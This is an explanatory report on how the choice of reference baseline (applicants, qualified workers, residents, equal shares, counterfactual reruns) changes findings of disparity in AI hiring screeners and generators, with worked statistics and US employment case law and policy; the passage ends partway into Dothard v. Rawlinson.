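# Choosing the reference baseline against which AI output disparities are judged

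## What a baseline is and how it can reverse a finding

A reference baseline is what an auditor compares an AI system's output with to decide whether it favours one group of people over another. Auditors cannot make that judgement without one. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 100 candidates and 11 of them belong to some minority. Eleven may be too few, about right or too many, depending on the minority's share of the applicants, of the people who could do the job, and of the people who live within reach of it. Auditors face the same difficulty with image generators and chatbots, which depict people who do not exist, so there is no applicant pool to compare them with.

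The problem is older than AI. Kaye and Stern (2025), in *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, a chapter for American judges and lawyers, give the example of an investment fund that returned 25% in 2021. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, returned 28.7% that year, so the fund's return looks like skill only without that comparison. The chapter also cites evidence that some funds attract investors by switching to an index that did worse, even when the new index fits the fund's strategy badly. The choice of baseline can sometimes determine the result, so Kaye and Stern want courts to find out why a researcher chose one comparison and whether another would give a different view.

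A disparity is the difference between a group's share or success rate in a system's output and the figure an auditor compares it with. The baseline is the population, distribution or other output from which the auditor takes that figure. A target is a baseline that someone has decided the output ought to match. If 30% of the adults in a district belong to some group, anyone may use that figure as a baseline. Claiming that 30% of a shortlist ought to come from the group makes the figure a target, and census data alone cannot justify that claim. *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for the fictional characters that language models invent.

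### Selection rates and impact ratios

The simplest measure of how a system treats a group is its selection rate, the number of group members the system selects divided by the number it evaluates. *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), from the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, requires yearly audits of hiring software and gives an example. If 100 Hispanic women apply and 40 get an interview after the software screens them, their selection rate is 40%.

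The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. A ratio of 1 means that both groups were selected at the same rate, and a ratio of 0.5 means that one was selected at half the rate of the other. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which four US federal agencies adopted jointly, enforcement officials generally treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially different selection rate that disadvantages a group. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on only a few decisions. The rule's official standing is now less secure. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission,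 one of the four agencies, had by October 2026 sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines.

When few people succeed, a ratio can make a disparity look large or negligible depending on whether it compares successes or failures. Kaye and Stern take a case where 5% of men and 1% of women are admitted. The difference is only four percentage points, yet women are one-fifth as likely as men to be admitted. The same figures give rejection rates of 99% for women and 95% for men, so women are 1.04 times as likely to be rejected, which makes the disparity look negligible.

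An impact ratio also has a built-in baseline, the applicant pool. The denominator of each selection rate counts only people the system judged, so the ratio leaves out anyone who never applied. To compare a shortlist with a wider population, an auditor has to compare the group's share of the shortlist with its share of that population and check whether the gap is larger than chance would explain.

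### How far a count strays by chance

Luck matters because even a perfectly neutral process misses the expected number most of the time. If a group makes up 20% of a large population and someone draws 100 people from it at random, the expected number from the group is 20, but 18 or 23 would surprise nobody. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how much such a count wanders. For n draws from a population in which the group's share is p, it is

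√(n × p × (1 − p))

A single draw adds one member of the group to the count with probability p, and otherwise adds none. The variance of that result, meaning its average squared distance from its expected value p, is p × (1 − p). The variances of independent draws add, so the variance of n draws is n × p × (1 − p). Taking the square root converts this to people, the unit of the count, and gives the standard deviation. With 100 draws and a share of 20%, the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8), which is 4.

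For large counts, about 95% of random draws land within two standard deviations of the expected number and about 99.7% within three. Here, chance alone would ordinarily produce between 12 and 28 members of the group. Chance can also produce a count outside that range, but it seldom does. Kaye and Stern's example is a panel of 350 potential jurors from a population that is half female, where the expected number of women is 175. A panel with 155 women would be 2.1 standard deviations short, and a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

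Courts look for gaps of two or three standard deviations for this reason. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the formula in a footnote to *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a jury-selection case, and observed that in large samples a gap greater than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that the draw was random. That threshold is a convention, not a sharp boundary. The calculation gives the probability that a neutral lottery would produce a result at least this lopsided. It does not give the probability that the process was neutral or identify what caused the gap. Justice Powell, who dissented, thought one could agree that a gap was not due to chance and still deny that anyone had discriminated intentionally.

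### One shortlist, four baselines

A hypothetical employer uses an AI screener to read job applications and choose which ones a recruiter will see. A thousand people apply, and the screener shortlists 100 of them. Group B accounts for 120 of the applicants and 11 of the people shortlisted. It makes up 20% of the workers in the area who are qualified for the job and 30% of the area's adult residents.

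The first baseline is the pool of applicants the screener judged. The screener selected 11 of the 120 applicants from group B (9.2%) and 89 of the other 880 (10.1%). The impact ratio is 0.91, well above the four-fifths threshold, so this comparison shows no problem. Comparisons with the other baselines use the standard deviation.

| Baseline | Group B's share | Expected among 100 | Standard deviation | Shortfall of the actual 11 |
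|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 12% | 12 | 3.2 | 0.3 standard deviations |
| Qualified workers | 20% | 20 | 4.0 | 2.25 standard deviations |
| Adult residents | 30% | 30 | 4.6 | 4.1 standard deviations |
| Equal halves | 50% | 50 | 5.0 | 7.8 standard deviations |

(Strictly, the formula suits draws from a population so large that each draw barely changes it. Picking 100 people from a fixed list of 1,000 trims the standard deviation for applicants from 3.2 to 3.1, which is too little to matter.)

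So the same 11 people can be an unremarkable, suspicious or overwhelming result. The figures are all calculated correctly and do not contradict each other, because each is the answer to a different question.

The comparison with applicants shows whether the screener passed over group B's applicants more often than other applicants. Near-equal selection rates could still hide unfair treatment if group B's applicants were better qualified on average. An auditor could not detect this from the counts alone.

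The comparison with qualified workers measures the combined effect of recruitment and screening. Group B makes up 20% of the people who could do the job but only 12% of those who applied, so most of this gap opened before the screener read any applications. The employer may have advertised in the wrong places or have a bad reputation among members of group B, or those members may have had better offers. The figure of 2.25 is consistent with any of these explanations.

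If residents are the baseline, the gap also includes the effects of schooling, training, earlier jobs and whatever else determines who becomes qualified. An even split is further removed still, because it ignores how many members of group B there are. A shortlist that matched the residents exactly, with 30 members of group B, would still fall four standard deviations short of an even split.

A hundred residents picked at random would include about 30 members of group B, a hundred qualified workers about 20, and a hundred applicants about 12. The shortlist has 11, which is 19 fewer than expected from the resident baseline. Ten of those 19 drop out before the employer is involved, eight between being qualified and applying, and one at the screener. An auditor who reported the 4.1 as a finding about the software would blame it for the absence of 18 people it had no chance to select. An employer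 who cited the 0.91 in response to a complaint about its recruiting would likewise fail to address the complaint.

The employer can't solve this by adjusting the screener either. Suppose it adjusts the screener until 20 members of group B make the shortlist, which matches their share of the qualified workforce. Group B's applicants now have a selection rate of 16.7%, against 9.1% for everyone else. Everyone else's impact ratio drops to 0.55, far below the four-fifths threshold, so the finding has reversed and the screener now favours group B when judged against applicants. Yet the number of group B members on the shortlist is still 2.2 standard deviations below what the group's share of residents would predict. No shortlist could match all four baselines at once, so someone has to decide which comparison fits the question.

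The number of decisions also affects how large a disparity appears. If the employer were ten times as large and every percentage stayed the same, the shortfall against qualified workers would grow from 2.25 to 7.1 standard deviations, while the impact ratio would remain at 0.91. A standard deviation figure depends on both the size of the gap and the number of decisions, so a large employer can have an alarming figure even when the gap is modest.

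### The kinds of baseline in use

Auditors of AI systems use the four baselines in the example and two others, the system's training data and its own output when the input changes.

| Baseline | What the auditor compares the output with | What a gap reflects |
|---|---|---|
| People judged | Everyone the system assessed | The system's own selections |
| People qualified | Workers able to do the job whom the employer could recruit | Recruitment and selection together |
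| Residents | The population of an area | Everything from schooling to selection |
| Equal shares | The same share for every listed group | Distance from an even split, whatever the population |
| Training data | The examples the system learned from | How far the system departs from its examples |
| Own output, changed input | The same system's result after one detail changes | The effect of that detail |

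Unlike the rest, the last of these needs no outside count of people. An auditor could run the same applications through the screener again with only the names changed and see whether the shortlist changes. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a method of this sort, in which the auditor replaces details that hint at a candidate's group with those of the advantaged group and measures how much the score shifts. If the decision doesn't use those details, the shift is exactly zero.

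Auditors can also use two baselines together. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compares AI-generated faces with United Nations figures for the world's population to measure how skewed the faces are overall. It also compares faces generated from emotional prompts with those the same model generated when the prompt named no emotion, which isolates what a word like "happy" adds to the model's existing skew.

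Jury cases based on gaps of this kind date back to 1881, but employment law has the longest record of disputes over which baseline to use, because jobs differ in the skills they require and how far people will travel for them. A large enough gap can also require an employer to justify how it hires, so both sides had reason to contest the baseline. They did so in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), which the U.S. Supreme Court sent back to the trial court partly to determine which area's teachers to include in the comparison.

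## First step: deciding what the gap is meant to show

A baseline is right or wrong only for a particular claim. Any of the figures in the screener example would mislead if an auditor used it to support the wrong claim. The auditor therefore has to decide what the gap should show before choosing a baseline. Calling the output "biased" doesn't settle this, because people use the word for at least four different claims.

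### Four claims and the baselines that fit them

| Claim | Baseline that can support it | In the screener example |
|---|---|---|
| The system treated like people differently | The system's own output with only the group signal changed, or applicants with equal qualifications | Unknown, since the counts include neither |
| The system screened out one group more | Everyone the system judged | Impact ratio of 0.91 |
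| The whole process produced an unrepresentative result | People qualified for the job and within reach of it | Shortfall of 2.25 standard deviations |
| The output misdescribes or under-represents a population | The population the output depicts | Does not arise, since a shortlist is not a picture of anyone |

Group totals can't show whether the screener treats similar people alike, because that depends on individual cases. Suppose the screener shortlists everyone above a fixed score. An auditor resubmits the 120 applications from group B under names more common in other groups and changes nothing else. If 15 now pass instead of 11, at least four applicants missed the shortlist because of their names. The original impact ratio of 0.91 hid this penalty because group B had stronger applicants by the screener's own standard. With the names changed, 12.5% of them passed (15 of 120), against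 10.1% of everyone else.

Conversely, swapping names may change nothing even though a screener rejects more people from group B. This happens if the screener ignores names but rejects anyone with a break in their employment history, and people in group B have had more breaks. American lawyers use "disparate treatment" for an employer treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, and "disparate impact" for a neutral practice, like the rule about career breaks, that harms one group more than another without adequate justification.

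A claim that the employer's shortlist is unrepresentative needs to name the population it should represent. If the job takes training, people with that training are the obvious choice. Comparing the shortlist with the area's residents addresses a broader claim about training and hiring across the area. That may well be the more important problem, but one employer's shortlist is an indirect way to study it.

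Claims about depiction apply to output that people take as a picture of the world. If the same employer asks an image generator for pictures of the local workforce for a recruitment leaflet, readers could reasonably expect the faces to resemble the area's workers. Comparing the pictures with a count of those workers can show whether they do. Someone who wants the leaflet to show an even split is setting a target, and a count of workers cannot determine what that target should be.

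### Effects and stages in US law

US employment law separates the same claims. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination at work, but for some years it was unclear whether a worker had to prove that the employer meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court settled the point in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971).

Duke Power ran a power station in North Carolina where, until 1965, Black employees could work only in the Labor Department. Its best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in any other operating department. When the company dropped that policy, it began requiring a high school diploma to transfer out of the Labor Department. On the day Title VII took effect, it also added two aptitude tests for new employees who wanted to work in any other department. The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose behind these requirements, so the appeals court upheld them.

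The Supreme Court accepted that finding about purpose but reversed the decision. It held that Congress had aimed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". A requirement that shut out Black workers was unlawful unless the employer could show that it related to job performance. Duke Power had never meaningfully studied whether its requirements did, and employees without diplomas were doing the work satisfactorily.

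The Court's evidence of exclusion came from outside the power station. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, against 12% of Black men, a ratio of 0.35. For the tests, the Court cited a separate case in which 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included both of Duke Power's, a ratio of 0.10. The power station had 95 employees, 14 of them Black, so its own figures would have covered few people. Statewide schooling figures are suitable evidence of how a diploma rule affects the people subject to it, but they would be poor evidence that Duke Power had passed over a particular man who had a diploma.

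The Court also did not treat the census figures as a target. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the law did not guarantee anyone a job regardless of qualifications and that it forbade preferences for any group, "minority or majority".

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide which part of a promotion process to measure. State employees had to pass a written test to be considered for permanent jobs as supervisors, and four Black employees who failed it sued. About a month before the trial, Connecticut made its promotions from the list of people who had passed, and it promoted Black candidates at a higher rate than white ones. At oral argument, counsel gave the numbers who passed, which make it possible to lay out the whole process.

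| Stage | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the test | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 206 of 259 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promotion after passing | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 35 of 206 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Whole process | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

Apart from rounding, the ratios for the two stages multiply to give the ratio for the whole process, so a later stage that favors a group can more than offset an earlier one that disadvantaged it. Dividing each group's rate by that of the most-selected group gives an impact ratio of 0.68 for Black candidates on the test and 0.59 for white candidates over the whole process. Both ratios are below four-fifths, but the group with the lower rate is different.

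Chance could plausibly produce the gap in promotions but hardly the gap on the test. When someone picks n people from a fixed list of N, the standard deviation is the figure from the earlier formula multiplied by √((N − n)/(N − 1)). This correction matters here because three-quarters of the candidates passed. With it, the gap on the test is about 3.8 standard deviations, and the gap in promotions, which rests on only 46 people, is about 1.7.

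Connecticut argued that its final result was a complete defence, but five of the nine justices disagreed. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that Title VII protects "any individual", so an employer can't justify excluding people with an unjustified test by showing that it treated other members of their group well. Justice Powell objected in dissent that disparate impact is by nature a claim about groups. He thought that workers who relied on group figures for one stage could not stop the employer from answering with group figures for the whole process.

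Powell had a point about the method of proof, since nobody can show a disparate impact on one person. But the four employees were challenging the test, and promotion rates can't settle that challenge because they reflect what Connecticut did with the people who passed.

Powell also saw that an employer could get around the ruling by dropping the pass mark and folding the test scores into one overall decision, which would leave no separate stage to challenge. Screening software makes this easy. Software that rejects applicants outright resembles Connecticut's test. If the software only gives a recruiter a score to weigh along with everything else, a court may count only the recruiter's final choices.

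### The dispute over what a disparity proves

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (National Women's Law Center, 2026) sets out the test in three steps. Workers must first show a significant disparity and connect it to a particular policy or practice. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the workers can still win by identifying another practice that would meet the employer's needs with less harm to the affected group.

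In *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), an executive order of April 23, President Trump made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". He told every agency to give its enforcement a low priority and to review pending cases and existing court orders that relied on it. He also told the Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides similar state laws.

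The order describes the doctrine as a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination when outcomes differ in certain circumstances. That description is hard to reconcile with the three steps, which require workers to tie the disparity to a practice and then let the employer justify the practice. In *Trump's Executive Order*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights accused the president of misunderstanding the law.

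The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, made a fuller legal argument on June 9, 2026, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had asked whether disparate-impact liability was constitutional as the EEOC interpreted it. The office answered that it was not. In its view, a disparity is evidence that can help reveal intentional discrimination, and liability should follow only when the circumstances strongly suggest that the employer intended to discriminate.

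The office worries mainly about what employers do to avoid being sued. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters did better on it. An employer could respond similarly to the screener in the earlier example by adjusting it until 20 members of group B make the shortlist. This changes who gets an interview in order to reach a number. If the groups are racial, the office would call that intentional discrimination against the applicants who lost their places, even if the adjustment never mentions race.

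To reduce that pressure, the office would read three limits into the law:

- **Business necessity.** An employer need only show that a practice is a rational, convenient or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. The office presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are job-related.
- **Causation.** Workers must show that the particular practice caused the disparity, and that neither outside factors nor the employer's other practices did.
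- **Alternatives.** Workers must prove that some other practice would cause less disparity and work equally well, taking its cost into account.

The office uses the requirement about alternatives to infer intentions from effects. If a different test would cost no more, predict performance just as well and exclude fewer people from a group, an employer who refuses to switch may want those people excluded. If the different test costs more or predicts performance less well, the refusal has an innocent explanation. This is a sensible way to infer motive, although some employers presumably keep a bad test out of habit.

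The argument is weakest on *Griggs*. The office suggests that the case carried a serious risk of intentional discrimination, and points out that Duke Power introduced its tests on the day the law took effect. The lower courts may have been too trusting of the company, but the Supreme Court did not rely on intent. It accepted that no one had shown an intention to discriminate and held that good intentions could not make the requirements lawful. The office itself describes its reading as an update to the framework, modelled on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 voting rights decision.

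On July 1, 2026, a group of former EEOC leaders, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, replied in a statement that the law firm Husch Blackwell summarised in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They argue that Title VII has always covered more than motives, because the 1964 text prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities. They object that the office relied heavily on Justice Scalia's opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and that *Callais* concerned the drawing of electoral districts. They also say that the office offered no evidence for its claim that the law pushes employers into decisions based on race.

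That last objection deserves some weight, because the case for reinterpreting the law depends on how employers behave. New Haven is a real example, but we can't tell from one city how common the behaviour is. The former leaders also worry about AI, and call disparate-impact law "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check whether automated systems create unjustified barriers. Screening software has no motive for a court to examine, so its effects are often the easiest thing to test.

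Supporters of the opinion see it as a return to judging individuals. The Center for Equal Opportunity, a conservative group, welcomed it as clearing the way for "a true meritocracy", according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

The opinion governs what federal agencies do, but it does not change the statute or bind the courts, and workers can still sue under Title VII themselves. In the opinion, the office criticised the EEOC's advice on criminal background checks, and in October the commission voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on that subject, as Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. Law360 reported the same month on a proposal that would go further and rescind the hiring guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

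Some states are moving the other way. New York has amended its human rights law so that a neutral practice can violate it through its effects, without proof of motive, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Employers might argue that the office's constitutional objections apply to state laws too, but nobody knows how courts would respond. Lawyers and labour economists who spoke to Bloomberg Government advised employers to keep measuring disparities, though some of the economists had noticed fewer new clients asking for broad audits.

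### What each view requires of the baseline

The two sides agree more about baselines than their rhetoric suggests. Both require workers to tie a disparity to a particular practice, so neither would let an auditor condemn a screener based only on a count of local residents. They disagree about which differences between applicants the auditor should set aside before comparing them.

A second hypothetical screener shortlists only people with a certain licence. It picks 6 of 120 applicants from group B (5%) and 88 of the other 880 (10%), an impact ratio of 0.5. In group B, 30 applicants (25%) hold the licence, compared with 440 (50%) of the others. Among licence holders, the selection rate is 20% for both groups (6 of 30 and 88 of 440), so the impact ratio is 1.

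If the legal test is about effects, the baseline is everyone who applied. The ratio of 0.5 starts the inquiry, and the employer has to show that the job needs the licence, even if it had no part in deciding who holds one. In *Griggs* the Court traced the difference in schooling to North Carolina's segregated schools, which Duke Power did not run, and still made the company justify its diploma rule.

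If a gap is meant to show intent, the baseline must exclude innocent causes. An employer who wants licensed staff will turn away unlicensed applicants whatever group they belong to, so the fair comparison is among licence holders, and there the gap disappears. An auditor taking this view would narrow the comparison further, to people with the same experience who applied for the same job at the same time. Any remaining gap would be harder to explain innocently, but it would also rest on fewer people, so chance could account for more of it.

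Narrowing the comparison is risky because someone must first decide which causes of the gap are innocent. Restricting it to licence holders assumes that the licence is a fair requirement. If the job doesn't need a licence, the narrower baseline hides the barrier that group B was complaining about. Duke Power's requirements would have easily passed such a comparison, because the company applied the same standards to Black and white candidates. An auditor who narrows the pool should therefore report the ratio before and after, and say who decided that the requirement was legitimate.

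A balanced final result also matters more when the question is intent. The majority in *Teal* rejected it as a defence of the test, but agreed that it might help an employer rebut an inference of intentional discrimination. On the Office of Legal Counsel's view, Connecticut's promotion figures would therefore count for more. They might also expose the state to a claim of unlawful racial preference. The appeals court had described the state's method of choosing among those who passed as an affirmative-action programme, a label Connecticut disputed, and the office regards most racial preferences in employment as unlawful.

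Rerunning an application with only the name changed is useful on either view. Nothing else differs between the two versions, so a lower score for one can't be due to schooling, licences or experience. It is harder to say whose intention the lower score would reveal when nobody deliberately wrote the penalty into the software.

### Write the claim first

Evaluators can avoid much of this confusion by writing the claim in a single sentence before looking up any population figure. The sentence should name the decision, the people subject to it, the groups being compared and how their outcomes differed. An evaluator might write, "Among the people who applied for this job in March, the screener shortlisted members of group B at a lower rate than everyone else." Anyone who reads that knows to ask for records of the March applicants rather than census data.

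"The hiring tool is biased against group B" fails the test because any of the four baselines in the original example could be used to measure it. A complaint about recruiting needs its own sentence, perhaps "Group B makes up a smaller share of our applicants than of the qualified workers we could have reached." The evaluator then has to find out who those workers are, and the screener is no longer relevant.

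Evaluators should decide what the gap is meant to show before they look at population figures, because those figures are easy to find and some will support the answer they want. An evaluator who already knows that group B makes up 12% of applicants and 30% of residents can hardly avoid noticing which figure gives the more welcome result. If the evidence later suggests a better claim, the evaluator can write a new one, keep the old one on file with its result, and explain the change.

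## Comparing against the people the system judged

If the claim is that a system screened out one group more than another, the baseline is the applicant pool. Employers usually have the applicant records already, so an auditor doesn't have to estimate the pool from a census. Deciding who belongs in the pool is harder, and that choice can make a large disparity disappear.

### From records to a ratio

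Auditors should settle who counts as an applicant before they look at who succeeded. They then need a record of who reached each stage. For screening software, that means recording at least who applied, who the software scored, who it passed, whose applications a recruiter opened and who got an offer.

The current text of the Uniform Guidelines (EEOC, 2024) requires employers to keep records showing how their selection procedures affect each sex and each racial or ethnic group. Employers with very many applicants may keep a suitable sample instead. If an employer has no such records, officials may infer adverse impact when a group's share of the workers in a job is lower than its share of the relevant labour market. An employer that keeps poor records can therefore be judged against the wider labour market instead of its own applicant pool.

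The EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, a commentary that the agencies behind the Guidelines adopted in 1979, gives the example of an employer that hires 48 of 80 white applicants (60%) and 12 of 40 Black applicants (30%). The impact ratio is 0.5, well below four-fifths.

The last step is to test whether chance could explain the gap. A third of these 120 applicants were Black, so if the 60 jobs were filled by random draw, 20 would go to Black applicants on average. The employer hired 12. The standard deviation, corrected for drawing from a fixed list, is 2.6, so the shortfall of 8 is about 3.1 standard deviations. When the counts are small, an auditor should instead use Fisher's exact test, which adds up the probabilities of every result at least as lopsided as the observed one.

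The agencies applied this procedure to the whole hiring process first and usually looked at separate steps only if the whole showed adverse impact. After *Teal*, checking only the overall result was risky, because a balanced final result did not excuse an earlier test that had an adverse impact.

They also compared men with women and racial groups with each other, but did not require comparisons of combined groups such as Black women. The EEOC reasoned that a procedure with no impact on either sex or any race was unlikely to affect a subgroup. This reasoning can be badly wrong. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and an employer selects 40 white men, 20 white women, 20 Black men and 40 Black women. The selection rate is 30% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants alike, yet white women and Black men are selected half as often as white men and Black women.

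### Where the four-fifths rule fails

The four-fifths rule takes no account of how many people an employer selects. The EEOC describes an employer that hires three of 20 men and one of 10 women. The impact ratio is 0.67, but the EEOC considers four hires too few to support a finding. No way of filling those four jobs could satisfy the rule. If the employer had hired two men and two women, the men's rate would have been half the women's, and the remaining splits would have produced even lower ratios.

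A larger example in the same commentary has 16 of 80 white applicants hired (20%) and three of 20 Black applicants (15%), a ratio of 0.75. Hiring one more Black applicant in place of a white one would have put the Black rate slightly ahead. With 19 hires, the results pass the four-fifths rule in both directions only if exactly four are Black. An employer that chose the 19 at random would pass about 24% of the time. It would break the rule against Black applicants about 44% of the time and against white applicants about 32% of the time.

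The agencies knew about this problem and advised against enforcement when changing one hire would reverse which group had the higher selection rate. They also allowed evidence from a longer period or from similar use of the procedure elsewhere. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006) gave further reasons for caution about the rule in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*.

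One reason not to rely on significance tests instead was that, as the EEOC pointed out, they often miss a large, real difference when an employer selects few people. A small firm could treat one group much worse for years without any single round of hiring showing a statistically significant difference.

Screening software more often has the opposite problem, because it judges so many people that even a small gap can be statistically significant. Suppose it judges 10,000 people from each of two groups and passes 50% of one and 48% of the other. The gap is 2.8 standard deviations, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the impact ratio is 0.96, and an auditor still has to decide whether two percentage points matter.

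The choice between comparing successes and comparing failures matters here too. In another of the EEOC's examples, a rule against arrest records disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of other white people. The ratio of their pass rates is 0.94, yet Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. The agencies would have treated that as adverse impact. An auditor should report the counts, both selection rates, the impact ratio and the significance test, since any one of them can mislead on its own.

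### What remains of the Guidelines

Federal agencies have been withdrawing from the Guidelines since the Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion against disparate-impact liability in June 2026. The Office of Personnel Management removed references to them from its hiring regulations (OPM, 2026). OFCCP's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) repeals the Labor Department's copy for federal contractors, effective October 26, but does not change other agencies' versions.

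The EEOC has been dismantling its version in two parts. Rubino and Clements (2026) report in *The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission Publishes Regulatory Agenda* that the agency's July agenda listed a final rule to rescind the interpretive provisions, planned for November 2026 and due to take effect in January 2027. A separate proposal would end the recordkeeping requirements. On June 24, the White House office that reviews regulations had renewed its approval of those requirements until June 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026).

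In October, Law360 reported that the rescission was under White House review, which is the latest firm news of it. The November date was only a target, so anyone citing the Guidelines as current should first check whether the EEOC has issued the final rule.

Federal enforcement had already weakened. In September 2025 the EEOC told its field offices to close all investigations of disparate-impact complaints by the end of the month, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). But workers can still sue, and Rubino and Clements advise employers to keep collecting the records they would need to defend themselves. Auditors can still calculate an impact ratio whatever happens to the rule, but it is harder to present 0.8 as the government's threshold.

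### Who counts as an applicant

The 1979 commentary defined an applicant loosely, as someone who had indicated an interest in being considered, perhaps only by asking. That became unworkable once people could send a résumé to hundreds of employers in an evening. In 2005 the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), the Labor Department office that policed federal contractors, adopted a narrower definition for online recruitment. An "Internet applicant" had to meet four conditions:

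- The person expressed interest in a job through the internet or a similar technology.
- The contractor considered the person for a particular position.
- The person's application showed that they had the basic qualifications.
- The person did not withdraw before receiving an offer.

Basic qualifications had to be objective, relevant to the job, and either advertised or fixed in advance, and they could not involve comparing applicants. For example, a contractor could require three years' experience, but could not define the pool as the most experienced tenth of applicants.

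Each condition removes people from the denominator of the selection rate. Suppose 2,400 people apply to an employer, 600 of them from group B. The employer hires 144 people, 24 of them from group B. The table applies the conditions one after another to the same hires.

| Who counts | Group B | Everyone else | Selection rates | Impact ratio | Shortfall in group B hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who applied | 600 | 1,800 | 4.0% and 6.7% | 0.60 | 2.4 standard deviations |
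| Those the employer considered | 480 | 1,600 | 5.0% and 7.5% | 0.67 | 1.9 standard deviations |
| Those with basic qualifications as well | 300 | 1,280 | 8.0% and 9.4% | 0.85 | 0.7 standard deviations |
| Those who also stayed to the end | 240 | 1,200 | 10.0% and 10.0% | 1.00 | None |

The employer's conduct is the same in every row. An auditor who reports only the last row would find no disparity, while one who reports only the first might blame the employer for rejecting people who had sent the same résumé everywhere.

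The right row depends on what removed people from the pool. If a basic qualification is unnecessary, the third row would hide the barrier it creates, as could happen with the licence in the earlier example. The third row can also hide a barrier that led people to withdraw. In this example, 20% of the qualified people in group B withdrew, compared with about 6% of everyone else. They may have had better offers, or they may have given up when the software demanded a recorded video interview. In its commentary, the EEOC also leaves out people who withdraw voluntarily, but warns that an employer may have to justify standards that discourage one group more than others.

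"Considered" is the hardest condition to apply to software. Under the 2005 rule, a contractor considered someone when it assessed the substance of their application against the qualifications for a job. It could limit the number it considered by taking a random sample or stopping at a fixed number, as long as the method did not depend on assessing anyone's qualifications. A recruiter who opens the first 500 applications to arrive has considered only 500 people. If software scores all 2,400 and the recruiter opens the 500 with the highest scores, the employer has considered everyone. Otherwise the employer could leave the people its software rejected out of the comparison.

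The rule applied only to federal contractors. The EEOC's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2004) set out the commission and its partner agencies' additional guidance on online applicants, but the EEOC's *Questions and Answers* on the subject now carries a notice that the document is no longer under consideration. OFCCP's definition disappeared with the contractor regulations in October 2026. It is still a useful checklist if the auditor reports how each condition affects the result.

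### When nobody applied

Recruiters also use software to search databases of professional profiles and rank people who may not know the job exists. None of them has expressed an interest in it, so under the 2005 definition there may be no applicants. New York City's audit law has a similar gap, because it covers only people who have applied for a specific job.

The closest equivalent to an applicant is anyone whose profile the software could have returned for that search. The 1979 commentary supports this reading. It used the word "candidate" for employees whom an employer considered for promotion without inviting applications, and it treated the procedure for identifying them as a selection procedure. The same reasoning fits a database search, although the agencies were not writing about one.

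Suppose a database has 4,000 profiles in the area where an employer is recruiting, 1,000 of them from group B. The recruiter's search terms leave 800 people, 120 of them from group B. The software ranks these 800 and the recruiter reads the top 50, of whom seven are from group B. Group B's impact ratio is 0.92 when calculated among the people who matched the search and 0.49 when calculated among all 4,000 profiles. Most of the disparity in the full database comes from the search terms rather than the ranking, because the terms kept 12% of group B and 23% of everyone else.

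An auditor who starts counting after the search would miss this. The employer should save the search terms, the number of people from each group before and after the search, and how far down the list the recruiter read. Reading the top 20 instead of the top 50 can change the selection rates even when the ranking is the same.

LinkedIn used the narrower pool, the people who matched a search, when it redesigned its recruiter search. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes reordering the results so that the mix of men and women near the top follows the mix in that pool. The pool is therefore a target as well as a baseline. The reordering corrects skew in the ranking but not any skew introduced by the search terms.

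### When a requirement keeps people from applying

Even perfect records can understate a disparity if people don't apply because they know about a requirement. The U.S. Supreme Court faced this problem in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977). Alabama had rejected Dianne Rawlinson's application to be a prison guard because she weighed less than the required 120 pounds. State law also required guards to be at least five feet two inches tall.

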